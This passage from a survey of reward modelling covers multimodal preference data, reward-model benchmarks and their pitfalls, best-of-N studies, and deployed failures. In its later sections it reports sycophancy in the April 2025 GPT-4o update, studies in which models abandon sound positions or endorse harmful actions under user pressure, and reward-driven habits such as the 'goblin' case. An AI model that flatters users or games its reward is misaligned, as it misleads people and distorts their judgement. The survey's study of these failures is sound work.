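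The team then trained LLaVA-OneVision, a 7-billion-parameter model, with a version of DPO that gives more weight to comparisons where the reward model's scores for the two responses differ widely. They report a 19.5% gain in conversational ability and a 60% improvement in safety. Both figures are relative changes averaged over benchmarks, and neither is a hallucination rate. The weighting probably reduces the influence of near-ties and careless labels. It also reduces the influence of comparisons on which reasonable people differ. If the reward model scores a wrong description of a picture much higher than a correct one, the policy learns that mistake more strongly.

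Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *DT2IT-MRM*, found that the way such datasets are built can let a reward model judge answers from the text alone. In MM-RLHF, the same few models answer every prompt, and the strongest model's answer tends to win. A reward model can then learn to recognise that model's writing style instead of checking its claims. Adding deliberate errors to answers is also risky, because a reward model may learn to spot the editing.

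The 2026 team therefore took all candidate answers to a prompt from a single model, chosen at random for each prompt, so that good and bad answers would share a style. If every answer was poor, another model wrote a better one using a reference answer. If every answer was good, the researchers added noise to the picture and had the original model answer again, which usually produced a worse answer in the same style. GPT-5.2 then scored the answers twice using the reference answer, once all together and once separately, to reduce the effect of their order. The researchers kept a pair only if the same answer scored higher both times.

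This produced 337,000 comparisons. The team added 133,000 more by turning human choices between generated images into questions about which of two images better fits a description. Adding cleaned versions of existing datasets brought the total to 929,000. When the team added the existing data without cleaning it, the reward model's accuracy across three benchmarks fell from 79.4% to 75.5%, even though the amount of data doubled. With cleaned data, accuracy rose to 80.5%.

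The effect on a policy's hallucinations was smaller. The researchers used their reward model to choose comparisons for DPO training of LLaVA-OneVision. This raised the policy's MMHal-Bench score from 2.93 to 3.18 out of 6, compared with 3.04 and 3.11 when they used two other reward models. The researchers did not measure how much the new reward model relies on the picture, so a test with images removed would still be useful.

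### Checking answers by rule

Some questions about pictures have answers that a program can check, such as the size of an angle in a diagram. In *Beyond Monolithic Rewards*, Gulhane and Indurthi (2025) used a rule to score responses to these questions and a learned reward model for everything else. About 16,200 of their 21,200 training prompts had checkable answers. The policy was a 3-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL.

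Across three tests of mathematics with pictures, average accuracy was 39.3% before training, 42.3% after training on the learned reward alone and 45.1% after training on the learned reward combined with rule-based checks. The combined reward included a bonus for following the required format, and without that bonus accuracy was 44.4%. The researchers also replaced the 7-billion-parameter reward model with a tiny model that measures how similar an answer is to a reference answer. With the rule-based checks, the tiny model led to 43.8% accuracy, compared with 42.3% for the large reward model alone. So for these tasks the checks mattered more than the quality of the learned reward. On two broader tests of university-level subjects, accuracy hardly changed.

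Training also made the answers shorter and often incomplete, the opposite of the length bias found in text. Gulhane and Indurthi added a penalty for wrong answers that are shorter than the shortest correct answer to the same prompt. If the shortest correct answer has 80 tokens, a wrong answer of 50 tokens loses reward for the missing 30, up to a limit, while the penalty doesn't apply to a wrong answer of 120 tokens. Answer length then stayed stable, and average accuracy in mathematics rose slightly to 45.5%, although it fell on one of the three tests.

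A policy can pass a rule that checks only the final answer without using the image. With four options, a policy that guesses at random is right a quarter of the time. A policy may also reach the right option through a false description of the image, and the rule would then reward the description along with the answer. The experiment measured accuracy but not hallucination, so it does not show whether the policy's descriptions became more truthful.

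### Video and sound

An answer about a video can also get the order of events wrong. For many questions about a clip, a model can take a shortcut and answer from a single frame. MM-RLHF represented each video by its first frame when selecting a varied sample, so the selection could not ensure that later events varied too. The idea behind mDPO could extend to video if, for questions where the order matters, the same answer were paired with a clip and with its reversed version.

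In their survey, Sharma and colleagues describe refined regularised preference optimisation, a method designed for video. Like Yu and colleagues' loss, it gives feedback on segments of an answer, so that a false claim about one moment doesn't lower the reward for the rest. It also applies a KL penalty at every token, which should limit how far the wording drifts while the policy learns to correct its claims. Ordinary DPO constrains the policy only loosely outside the answers in the data. Sharma and colleagues report fewer hallucinations, but their account is second-hand and therefore weaker evidence than the experiments with images.

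None of the image experiments above trained on sound, so their results may not apply to it. *A Survey of Generative Categories and Techniques in Multimodal Generative Models* (Han, Mubarak and colleagues, 2025) treats speech as a separate task because a system has to handle intonation, the speaker's identity and the acoustic conditions. A reward model that reads only a transcript would miss all three. It could give a high score to a cheerful reply to someone who sounds upset, just as a reward model that ignores images can give a high score to a description of the wrong scene.

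### Generated images and video

When a model generates images or video, the reward model scores how good the output looks and how well it matches the written request, and the generator can improve one at the expense of the other. Han and colleagues conclude from comparisons within published studies that gains in preference need not make images more relevant to the request, and that optimising a reward can make the images generated for one request more alike. This loss of variety follows from the formula for the optimal policy. When λ is small, even a modest lead in score can make one kind of picture far more common than the rest, although people may like the others nearly as much. Han and colleagues also warn that an improved score should be confirmed with a measure not used in the optimisation. Video also needs tests of movement over time, because every frame can look right while the motion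 is impossible.

### Human and AI-made comparisons

Sun and colleagues paid 30 cents per comparison in 2023. Detailed judgements take more work. For MM-RLHF, a question that called for a long answer took an annotator over eight minutes on average. The dataset has 9,575 such questions, so annotating them took more than 1,270 hours, not counting checks by the eight experts who supervised the work. AI-made comparisons require computation instead of annotators, so Zhang, Zhao and colleagues could assemble hundreds of thousands of them.

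In 2025, *MM-RLHF* justified the expense of human labelling by arguing that even GPT-4o was much worse than human experts at comparing answers about pictures. Later models interpret images better, and the 2026 pipeline also gave the labeller a reference answer, so it had to do much less of the interpretation itself. Those reference answers came from the same datasets as the prompts. A user's own photograph has no reference answer, so an AI labeller may overlook the same details as the policy.

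Zhang, Zhao and colleagues trained one reward model on 50,000 of their AI-made comparisons and a second on 50,000 human comparisons from MM-RLHF. Across three benchmarks, the first model agreed with the labels 77.5% of the time and the second 71.2%. On one benchmark the second model did barely better than guessing, which fits the suspicion that it had learned style. But on the benchmark drawn from MM-RLHF, it reached 94.7% and the first model 77.1%. The model trained on AI-made data therefore generalized better across benchmarks but missed much of what MM-RLHF's annotators valued, unless the second model's lead on their benchmark also came from learning style.

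Using an AI labeller also changes who decides what counts as a good answer. GPT-5.2 scored each answer on six criteria, including accuracy, completeness and creativity, and set the weight of each criterion. Raters who disagree about whether a description should be brief or thorough have no influence on those weights.

Cleaning existing datasets raises the same concern, because it included MM-RLHF's human comparisons. Several reward models voted on each comparison, and the researchers reversed the recorded preference where the vote went most strongly against it. The final reward model agreed with MM-RLHF's annotators on 89.4% of 170 test comparisons with the cleaned data, and on 92.9% with the original data. The difference is only six comparisons, so it may be chance. A reversed label may correct a careless annotator or overrule one whose taste differs from what the reward models favored,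 and researchers can't tell which from the vote.

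## Benchmarks of reward models for text and other media

Developers usually compare reward models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts, each with two answers, one labeled as better. The reward model scores both answers without access to the label and is correct if it scores the better one higher. Random guessing gives 50% accuracy. Developers can test language models used as judges in the same way.

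Measuring a reward model's accuracy on a benchmark takes much less work than training a policy and asking people about its answers. But accuracy depends only on which of two answers the model scores higher. A reward model that scores the better answer 0.01 higher gets the same credit as one that scores it 10 higher, although training on them could produce very different policies. The answers also come from models that the benchmark's makers chose, and a developer's own policy may make different mistakes.

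### Text

The best-known benchmark for text is RewardBench (Lambert et al., 2024), which covers chat, reasoning and safety. Leading reward models soon answered nearly all of it correctly, so Malik et al. (2025) built a harder version, RewardBench 2. They collected new prompts written by people, because prompts from existing tests may also appear in training data. On most items the reward model has to score one good answer above three bad ones, so random guessing is right 25% of the time. Reward models scored about 20 percentage points lower on average than on the first version.

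Part of such a drop comes from choosing among four answers instead of two. A reward model that ranks any two answers correctly 90% of the time would pick the best of four only 73% of the time if its errors were independent.

RewardBench 2 also includes questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. On these questions, the reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one without strongly preferring one right answer to another. *You Only Judge Once* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes the new version as more strongly correlated with a reward model's usefulness in practice.

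### Images, video, audio and 3D

VL-RewardBench has 1,247 pairs of answers to questions about images. Of these, 749 test for hallucination, 317 for reasoning and 181 for general quality. Overall accuracy therefore depends mostly on the hallucination pairs, and some papers instead report macro accuracy, the unweighted average of the accuracies in the three categories. Multimodal RewardBench is larger, with 4,711 released pairs on correctness, general preference, knowledge, mathematics, coding, safety and questions about images.

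MM-RLHF-RewardBench has only 170 pairs, but several of them share a prompt. This allows a stricter measure, Acc+, which counts a prompt as correct only if the reward model orders all its pairs correctly. The published Acc+ values are consistent with 46 prompts, so one prompt can change Acc+ by about two points.

Omni-RewardBench, from *Omni-Reward*, covers nine tasks across text, images, video, audio and 3D objects. Each of its 3,725 items states a criterion, so the better of two answers can change with the criterion. In the version of the test that allows ties, the strongest model tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got 66.5% right. Most of the models tested were from 2024 and early 2025.

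In April 2026, Yang and colleagues released two benchmarks in which the reward model must pick the best of four answers. The image set has 240 prompts, for which people ranked answers from eight models. The video set has 495 questions and draws on about 94,000 human comparisons between answers from 19 models.

Multimodal RewardBench also has a successor from 2025, with 1,000 pairs for each of four tasks: generating images, editing them, writing text interleaved with images, and reasoning. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 59.7% for GPT-4o as a judge and 64.6% for Alibaba's Qwen3-VL 32B.

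### The scores

The most comparable recent scores come from Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, who collected results on three benchmarks in April 2026 and re-ran several of the models themselves. DT2IT-MRM is their own reward model. All figures are percentages, and the VL-RewardBench column gives overall accuracy.

| Model | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | MM-RLHF-RewardBench | MM-RLHF, Acc+ |
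|---|---|---|---|---|
| DT2IT-MRM | 83.5 | 79.3 | 89.4 | 71.7 |
| BaseReward | 82.2 | 72.8 | 91.8 | 80.4 |
| Skywork-VL Reward | 73.1 | 74.4 | 65.9 | 41.3 |
| UnifiedReward-Think | 73.0 | 62.1 | 71.2 | 39.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.2 | 75.3 | 68.2 | 41.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.3 | 71.9 | 82.4 | 65.2 |
| IXC-2.5-Reward | 65.8 | 66.6 | 71.2 | 50.0 |
| R1-Reward | 50.8 | 53.0 | 47.7 | 21.7 |

BaseReward's lead over DT2IT-MRM on the smallest benchmark is four pairs. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also warn that BaseReward's published category scores on VL-RewardBench are inconsistent with its overall score, and nobody outside its team can check them because the model isn't public. Yang and colleagues' reward model, which has only 4 billion parameters, scored 73.2% on Multimodal RewardBench and reached a macro accuracy of 82.2% on VL-RewardBench, where DT2IT-MRM reached 77.0%.

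Accuracy varies widely between the categories that the averages combine. DT2IT-MRM got 91.3% of VL-RewardBench's hallucination pairs right but only 63.0% of the general ones. On coding in Multimodal RewardBench, its accuracy was 52.6%, barely better than chance, which its developers attribute to a lack of code in their training data. GPT-5.2 was right on 99.8% of the safety pairs but only 57.5% of those that test general preference.

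Video and sound are harder still. On Yang and colleagues' video set, no model picked the best of four answers more than 53% of the time. A judge that was right on 80% of pairs would find the best of four about half the time if its errors were independent, so 53% is better than it sounds. On the image set, GPT-5 reached 87% and the next best model 73%, but GPT-5 had written some of the answers and may have favoured its own. On Omni-RewardBench, models did worst at judging generated audio and edited images. With ties excluded, the few models that could take the generated audio test averaged 52.6%, where guessing gives 50%.

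### How far to trust a published score

R1-Reward's developers reported 82.2% on Multimodal RewardBench. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues found that the original test always showed the better answer first, so a judge that always chose the first answer would have scored 100%. When they re-ran the model with the order randomised, it scored 53.0%. Some of the drop may have occurred because the model often repeated itself until no verdict could be extracted.

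Scores for general language models depend heavily on how researchers ask them for a verdict. *Learning What Matters* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a macro accuracy of 36.9% for Qwen2.5-VL 7B on VL-RewardBench, while Zhang, Zhao and colleagues report 49.5% and Yang and colleagues report 66.7%. The same model on the same questions ranges from well below chance to about the level of a specialised reward model, so a difference of a few points between models tested in separate papers means very little.

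Reward models may also have been trained on benchmark items. Li and colleagues found that 326 of VL-RewardBench's 1,247 items overlap with RLAIF-V, a popular training set. Models they had fine-tuned on RLAIF-V got 80% of the overlapping items right, compared with 60–64% for models not trained on it, but had no such lead on the remaining items. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues trained on a cleaned version of RLAIF-V, but say they removed samples that overlapped with the benchmarks.

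### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

Even an honest, reproducible accuracy leaves out how far apart the scores are. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), Razin and colleagues proved that this can matter more than accuracy for the speed of training. For a single prompt, suppose that each answer y has its own parameter θ_y, and that its probability is proportional to e^(θ_y). The slope that training follows is then

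∂E[r]/∂θ_y = π(y) · ( r(y) − E[r] ).

If the reward model gives nearly the same score to all the answers that the policy tends to write, the gradient of the expected reward is close to zero and training hardly changes the policy.

Suppose four equally likely answers have true rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3. One reward model scores them 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, so it orders all six pairs correctly. Another scores them 1, 0, 2 and 3, so it gets one pair wrong and is 83% accurate. A small training step using the less accurate model raises the average true reward 80 times as much as an equally small step using the fully accurate one.

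In this example, multiplying the first model's scores by 100 would solve the problem. In practice, the spread of scores differs from prompt to prompt, so no single factor works for all of them. The spread also depends on the policy. If good answers score 1 and bad ones 0, the variance of the reward is p(1−p), where p is the chance that the policy gives a good answer. The variance is 0.25 for a policy that gives good answers half the time, and about 0.001 for one that gives them once in a thousand tries. One policy can therefore learn quickly from a reward model while another learns hardly anything from the same model. Razin and colleagues also proved this, and their experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters supported the theory.

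The result concerns the speed of training, not its eventual outcome. A wide spread also doesn't help if the scores are wrong, because the policy then moves quickly in the wrong direction. But real training runs stop after a limited number of steps, so a developer choosing between reward models should check the spread of their scores on the policy's own answers, which standard accuracy scores cannot show.

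### Accuracy and the policies that result

Few studies directly compare benchmark accuracy with the performance of trained policies, and their results are mixed. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues used three reward models to pick the best of four answers from each of three vision-language models on three tests. DT2IT-MRM, which had the best benchmark scores, gave the best results in all nine cases. Skywork-VL Reward, which beats IXC-2.5-Reward on the two larger benchmarks, also beat it in eight of the nine.

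In their DPO experiment on LLaVA-OneVision, described earlier, DT2IT-MRM again came first among the same reward models, but IXC-2.5-Reward beat Skywork-VL Reward on all three tests. Two of those tests were also in the best-of-four trial, where Skywork-VL Reward did better with the same vision-language model. The ranking of two reward models can therefore depend on how the developer uses their scores. However, these results come from single training runs, and the two reward models differed by only about one to two points on the tests scored out of 100.

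Yang and colleagues' reward model reads all the candidate answers together before scoring them. When trained on the same 73,000 examples, this joint model averaged 64.8% across six benchmarks and an ordinary model, which scores each answer separately, averaged 54.0%. The researchers also used each reward model to train a policy with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which draws several answers to each prompt and rewards each one according to how it compares with the others. Training with the joint model raised the policy's win rate on open-ended questions about images from 54.6% to 60.2%, compared with 55.8% for the ordinary model.

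Here the more accurate kind of reward model also trained the better policy. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the joint scoring, which they think gives a more informative and stable signal. The comparison includes only two kinds of reward model, so it doesn't show whether accuracy, stability or something else made the difference.

For text, Li and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Xueru Wen and colleagues in which policies trained with similarly accurate reward models performed quite differently.

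### The October 2026 study of best-of-N

Li and colleagues tested whether benchmark rank predicts how well a reward model selects among a policy's own answers. They trained their reward models without human preferences. Each consists of a frozen Qwen3-VL model and one small linear layer, with 2,048 weights in the smallest version, that reads the model's internal state partway through the network. The training data were image captions from the web, each paired with a second caption, usually an altered copy of the first. For example, "two brown horses beside a red fence" might become "two brown horses beside a blue fence". The linear layer learned to score the original higher. The team used labelled comparisons only to choose which part of the network to read.

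The largest version scored 72.4% on VL-RewardBench, compared with 65.8% for GPT-4o, and scored about the same as GPT-4o on Multimodal RewardBench and its successor. GPT-4o is now an old baseline, and DT2IT-MRM scores 11 points higher on VL-RewardBench. But the method uses about a thousandth of the computation of full fine-tuning.

Reward models with similar overall scores can have different strengths. In one study, researchers trained two reward models on separate sets of altered captions, split by whether a standard image–text matching model detected the alteration. The two scored 59.7% and 60.3% on the main categories of Multimodal RewardBench. On VL-RewardBench, however, the second reward model was 6.4 points better at detecting hallucinations and 6.6 points worse at judging reasoning.

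An average across categories can reverse the ranking of two reward models. On Multimodal RewardBench as a whole, the scorer built on the 2-billion-parameter model got 70.8% and the one built on the 8-billion-parameter model got 65.9%. Without the safety and image-question categories, the smaller scorer got 60.2% and the larger one 65.8%. On the safety pairs, the smaller scorer got 99.8% right and the larger one 18.7%. Li and colleagues attribute this difference to length, since the smaller scorer tended to prefer short answers and the larger one long answers.

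For the main test, Qwen3-VL models with 2 and 8 billion parameters each wrote 16 answers to each of 2,500 prompts, and the scorers chose among them. The researchers compared the scorers with simple methods that need no training. These included a majority vote among the 16 answers and the log-likelihood judge, which picks the answer to which an unmodified language model assigns the highest probability. The 2-billion-parameter version of this judge used here is poor by the usual standard, scoring 56.9% on VL-RewardBench. The table shows how often each method chose a correct answer to 500 hard questions about photographs.

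| Method of choosing | Answers from the 2B model | Answers from the 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 67.2% | 64.8% |
| Majority vote | 73.6% | 66.8% |
| Log-likelihood judge | 71.4% | 76.0% |
| Smaller trained scorer (2B) | 74.2% | 77.6% |
| Larger trained scorer (8B) | 76.2% | 74.0% |
| Perfect choice | 94.0% | 88.4% |

The smaller scorer beat the larger one by 3.6 points on answers from the 8-billion-parameter model, although the larger one ranks higher on VL-RewardBench. The larger scorer did better on answers from the other model, but that difference is within the noise. The log-likelihood judge did not differ significantly from the smaller trained scorer, even though its benchmark score was about ten points lower.

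The set of answers to choose from mattered more. On most questions, the 8-billion-parameter model gave the same answer most of the time. Its most common answer was wrong on 32% of the questions, so any outside judge could improve on the majority vote. On two established tests of mathematics and university subjects, where agreement was a better sign of correctness, majority vote beat the trained scorers by 1.4 to 3.8 points.

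None of the scorers trained on altered captions helped with describing images. The policies' default captions mentioned an object that wasn't in the picture 37% of the time. Always choosing the best of 16 captions would have reduced this to 8%, but the scorers' choices were no better than the default. The scorers had learned to detect edits, and ranked an original caption above a copy with a deliberate error at least 93% of the time, but they couldn't tell which of 16 unaltered captions was the most truthful.

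The team then retrained the smallest scorer on the policies' successes and failures, identified by automatic checks. Using the retrained scorer to choose captions reduced the share that mentioned an object absent from the image from 37% to 32%, but the scorer's accuracy on VL-RewardBench fell to 61.5%. It did slightly better than before on the reasoning part of Multimodal RewardBench's successor, so the abstract's claim that such retraining lowers the score on every reward benchmark is too strong. The same automatic check supplied the caption labels and measured the result, so the captions may not have become more truthful in other ways.

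Li and colleagues tested each scorer with only one random seed, and Claude both wrote and verified the hard questions. Best-of-N results depend only on which answer scores highest, so they don't measure the spread of the scores. Training a policy with DPO on comparisons chosen by a scorer reduced the share of captions that mention absent objects from 44.6% to 39.0%, but training on randomly labelled comparisons also reduced it, to 41.2%. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that the choice of scorer matters for training.

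### The earlier correlation above 0.9

An earlier result seems to contradict this. Li and colleagues reported in 2025 that the accuracy of generative judges on their benchmark, VL-RewardBench, had a correlation above 0.9 with best-of-N accuracy on MMMU-Pro, a test of university-level questions with images.

Both results can hold, partly because ability varied much more in one group of judges than in the other. General language models' published scores on VL-RewardBench range from about 30% to 70%, whereas Li and colleagues' two main scorers are about a point apart. Suppose usefulness equals accuracy plus an unrelated error, and accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 points across a group of judges. A correlation of 0.9 between accuracy and usefulness then implies that the error has a standard deviation of about 4.8 points. In a group whose accuracy has a standard deviation of only 1 point,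 the same error reduces the correlation to about 0.2. A benchmark that separates good judges from bad ones can therefore be of little help in choosing between two good ones.

The kind of judge probably matters too. A model that writes out its reasoning often has to solve the question to judge the answers, and that ability helps it on both the benchmark and MMMU-Pro. A linear layer trained on altered captions can do well on a benchmark by recognising differences that resemble its training data, but these may be rare among one policy's answers. The earlier correlation also involved a single test, while Li and colleagues used several tasks, and the value of an outside judge varied between them. Nobody has yet run both kinds of judge on the same sets of answers, so it is unknown how much each explanation contributes.

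Very low benchmark accuracy can still be a useful warning. One of Li and colleagues' scorers had learned to prefer captions written by people to captions written by the policy. It got only 36% of Multimodal RewardBench right, and the captions it chose were less truthful than captions chosen at random. Among serious candidates, I would use benchmarks to discard the worst, then test the rest on answers from the policy they will score, as Li and colleagues also recommend.

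### One correct preference per pair

All these benchmarks need a single right answer for each comparison, even where people disagree, so their makers remove the disagreement. Omni-RewardBench leaves out pairs on which its annotators disagreed. For their video set, Yang and colleagues combined the annotators' choices into a network of preferences between answers, then deleted about 22% of the links to remove all cycles. Some of the deleted links were surely mistakes, but groups with consistent but different preferences can also produce cycles.

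Researchers filter training data in similar ways. Chen and colleagues kept a comparison only if three language models all agreed with its recorded label, and so discarded 22% of their data.

Where contested pairs remain, a reward model scores higher by matching the majority's preference. Suppose 60% of people prefer a brief answer to every question in a set and 40% prefer a detailed one. If the labels follow the majority, a reward model that always favours brevity scores 100%, although it is wrong for 40% of people on every question. A model that correctly predicts the 60–40 split also scores 100%, so the score doesn't show whether a model accounts for the disagreement. A personalised reward model that correctly predicted the minority's preference for detail would score 0%.

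Allowing ties doesn't solve the problem of split votes, because a tie means that people see no difference between two answers, whereas a split means that they prefer different ones. Stating the criterion helps more, because people who disagree about the value of brevity can still agree on which answer is briefer. But the developer then has to decide which criteria to apply for which users, and accuracy on the benchmark doesn't settle that. Benchmarks could also keep every annotator's choice and test whether a reward model predicts what share of annotators chose each answer, or report its accuracy separately for each group of people.

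## What deployed systems have shown

Benchmarks can only detect the faults their makers thought to test for. Once a company releases a model, millions of people use it for their own purposes, which reveals other faults. The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI started releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

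OpenAI published two explanations. The shorter one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), attributes it to a combination of changes. OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's published rules (the Model Spec), and whether users like them. The changes in the April update included fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

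Changes that pass separate tests can fail together. Suppose the main reward scores a candid answer 1 higher than a flattering one, and two changes each shift the balance by 0.6 towards flattery. The candid answer still leads by 0.4 with either change alone, but the flattering answer leads by 0.2 with both. If the reference policy finds the two answers equally likely and λ is 0.1, the optimal policy favours the candid answer by about 55 to 1 with one change and the flattering answer by about 7 to 1 with both. These numbers are invented because OpenAI has not published the real weights.

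Thumbs ratings also differ from the comparisons that reward models usually learn from. A user who clicks thumbs-up has seen only one answer to their own question and doesn't know what a more candid answer would have contained. Raters' tendency to prefer answers that agree with them should be especially strong in that situation.

OpenAI's tests missed the problem for two reasons. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although the company was researching related issues. And in the A/B test, which gave the new version to a small share of users, people seemed to like it. That test relied partly on thumbs ratings, so it was unlikely to expose a fault that came from optimising them. Some expert testers did report that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the metrics than to their impressions.

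OpenAI has since promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release checks, give more weight to expert testers, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even subtle updates. In the shorter post, OpenAI promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily in training, but neither post explains how it would measure that satisfaction.

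### Flattery in later models

The rollback removed one version of one model, and milder flattery remains common. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) tested eight recent models in conversations where a simulated user pressed for agreement over five messages. In one scenario, a user anxious about a performance review wants help to justify manipulating test data. A language model then judged whether the tested model had given unwarranted agreement, praise or help.

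With an ordinary system prompt, the models failed in 26% (Grok 4.6) to 64% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of the 390 scenarios on flattery, and GPT-6 Astra failed in 27%. The most common fault was giving up a sound position because the user insisted, without offering new evidence. Of the failures the judge cited, 94% came after the first reply, so a single-question test would have missed nearly all of them.

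These rates do not describe ordinary use, because the researchers wrote two versions of every scenario and, if DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed only one, kept the version it failed. This makes the test harder for every model, and probably hardest for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which was one of the eight models tested.

Instructions to put accuracy first cut flattery failures to 3% for GPT-6 Astra and 7% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, so the models could give less flattering answers but did not do so by default. The same instructions also made them colder. In 110 scenarios that tested whether a model responds properly to what users say about their feelings and choices, Astra's failure rate rose from 1% to 15% and Gemini's from 5% to 42%. A prompt that asked for both accuracy and proportionate warmth cut Astra's flattery failures to 8% without this side effect, though Pulipaka and colleagues had tuned that prompt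 against their own scoring rules.

Evidence is mixed on whether sycophancy is becoming more or less common. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) compares three generations of Google's Gemini and reports an average sycophancy score of 1.43 for version 2.0, 1.83 for 2.5 and 1.48 for 3.0. The rise in 2.5 was statistically significant but small, and 3.0 did not improve on 2.0. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) covers models from many developers and finds no significant trend since 2024. Every model tested gave users more considerations in favour of their view than against it. Developers report more progress. Anthropic, for example, says Claude Opus 4.5 scored 70–85% lower than its predecessor on sycophancy and encouraging delusions, but these results come from the company's own tests.

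### Effects on users

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that people don't discount flattering answers. The researchers first measured how often 11 deployed models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. One set of prompts came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. On 2,000 posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. They also endorsed 47% of the actions on a list of potentially harmful ones, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

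In the most realistic of three experiments, 800 Americans discussed a real conflict of their own for eight rounds with a chatbot instructed either to endorse or to disapprove of what they had done. Afterwards, people who had talked to the endorsing version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than the other group, and half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. In the other two experiments, participants read a reply to an imagined conflict, and neither giving the reply a colder tone nor labelling it as AI-written reduced its effect on their judgement.

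The experiments had no neutral chatbot for comparison, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people more apologetic. They also measured intentions immediately afterwards, not later behaviour. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* gives some reason for caution about wider effects, since it found that chatbots made more flattering did not polarise participants' choices. Both findings can be right, because polarised choices are a different outcome from how people judge their own part in a quarrel.

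The most worrying result for training is that participants preferred the chatbot that distorted their judgement. Anthropic found something similar in real use. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for conversations with Claude that could lead users to false beliefs, to moral judgements that aren't their own, or to actions at odds with their values. Severe cases were rare. The most common type, a severe risk of false beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand of 1.5 million ordinary conversations. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

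The ratings were also above average where users appeared to have adopted a false belief. But they were well below average where users had acted on Claude's advice and then, in many cases, said they regretted it. So users tend to reflect a harm in their thumbs ratings only once they have noticed it, which supports collecting feedback after the consequences are known. The evidence is correlational, though. People who rate conversations are not typical users, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different answer.

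### How much preference training contributes

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, examined whether preference training is to blame for flattery in general, as OpenAI's account might suggest. The study used three open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers have released a copy from each stage of training. The researchers ran three tests of sycophancy on every copy, measuring whether the model abandons a correct answer under pressure, adopts the user's opinions, or validates users who ask for personal advice.

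Most of the sycophancy appeared before preference training. On the advice test, the models' sycophancy scores rose from 41–53% after pretraining to 75–84% after supervised training on example answers. Preference training then raised sycophancy in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by 4.2 percentage points on average. In the other five, sycophancy stayed the same or fell.

This fits the covariance explanation of flattery, in which optimisation can only amplify what the reference policy already does, by an amount that depends on the reward. It doesn't contradict OpenAI's account, because none of the three models was trained on a reward like the one from ChatGPT users' ratings. Human preferences may still contribute indirectly, because developers often take example answers from existing chatbots, and a new model may inherit flattery that an older one learned from preference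 training. But removing the bias from the comparisons is unlikely to eliminate flattery if the supervised data still contains flattering examples.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues wrote 360 prompts, such as requests to settle a moral question for the user, that were likely to elicit a harmful kind of deference. They drew 32 answers to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and used a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers to choose among them. The chosen answers were about as likely to encourage such deference as answers picked at random. Careful training had apparently kept much of the bias in raw user ratings out of the reward model, but the resulting reward did not discourage the deference.

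### The goblins

A newer case shows that a small reward can have widespread effects. After releasing GPT-5.1 in November 2025, OpenAI noticed that the word "goblin" had become 175% more frequent in ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the increase to an optional personality called Nerdy. Only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses used this personality, but they contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. These responses had nearly 80 times as many mentions per response as all others.

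The investigators compared answers to the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the answers with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets they checked. Training had applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet use of the words grew by nearly the same proportion without the prompt. OpenAI thinks it made this worse by reusing model-written answers as supervised examples, because each generation of models then learned the habit from the previous one. When OpenAI searched the supervised data for GPT-5.5, it found many mentions of goblins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

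OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had already begun training, so the company had to use an instruction in the prompt to suppress the model's mentions of goblins. The post does not say whether the Nerdy reward came from human comparisons or from a language model judging answers against a description of the style. The case is therefore good evidence that a flawed reward can affect behaviour outside its intended setting, but not that human preferences caused the flaw.

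### Leaderboards built on votes

Companies also compete directly for people's preferences on LMArena, where visitors vote between answers from two anonymous models. LMArena rates the models with a Bradley–Terry fit, so its ranking has the properties of the Borda count. A high rating is good publicity, which gives developers a reason to optimise for the votes themselves.

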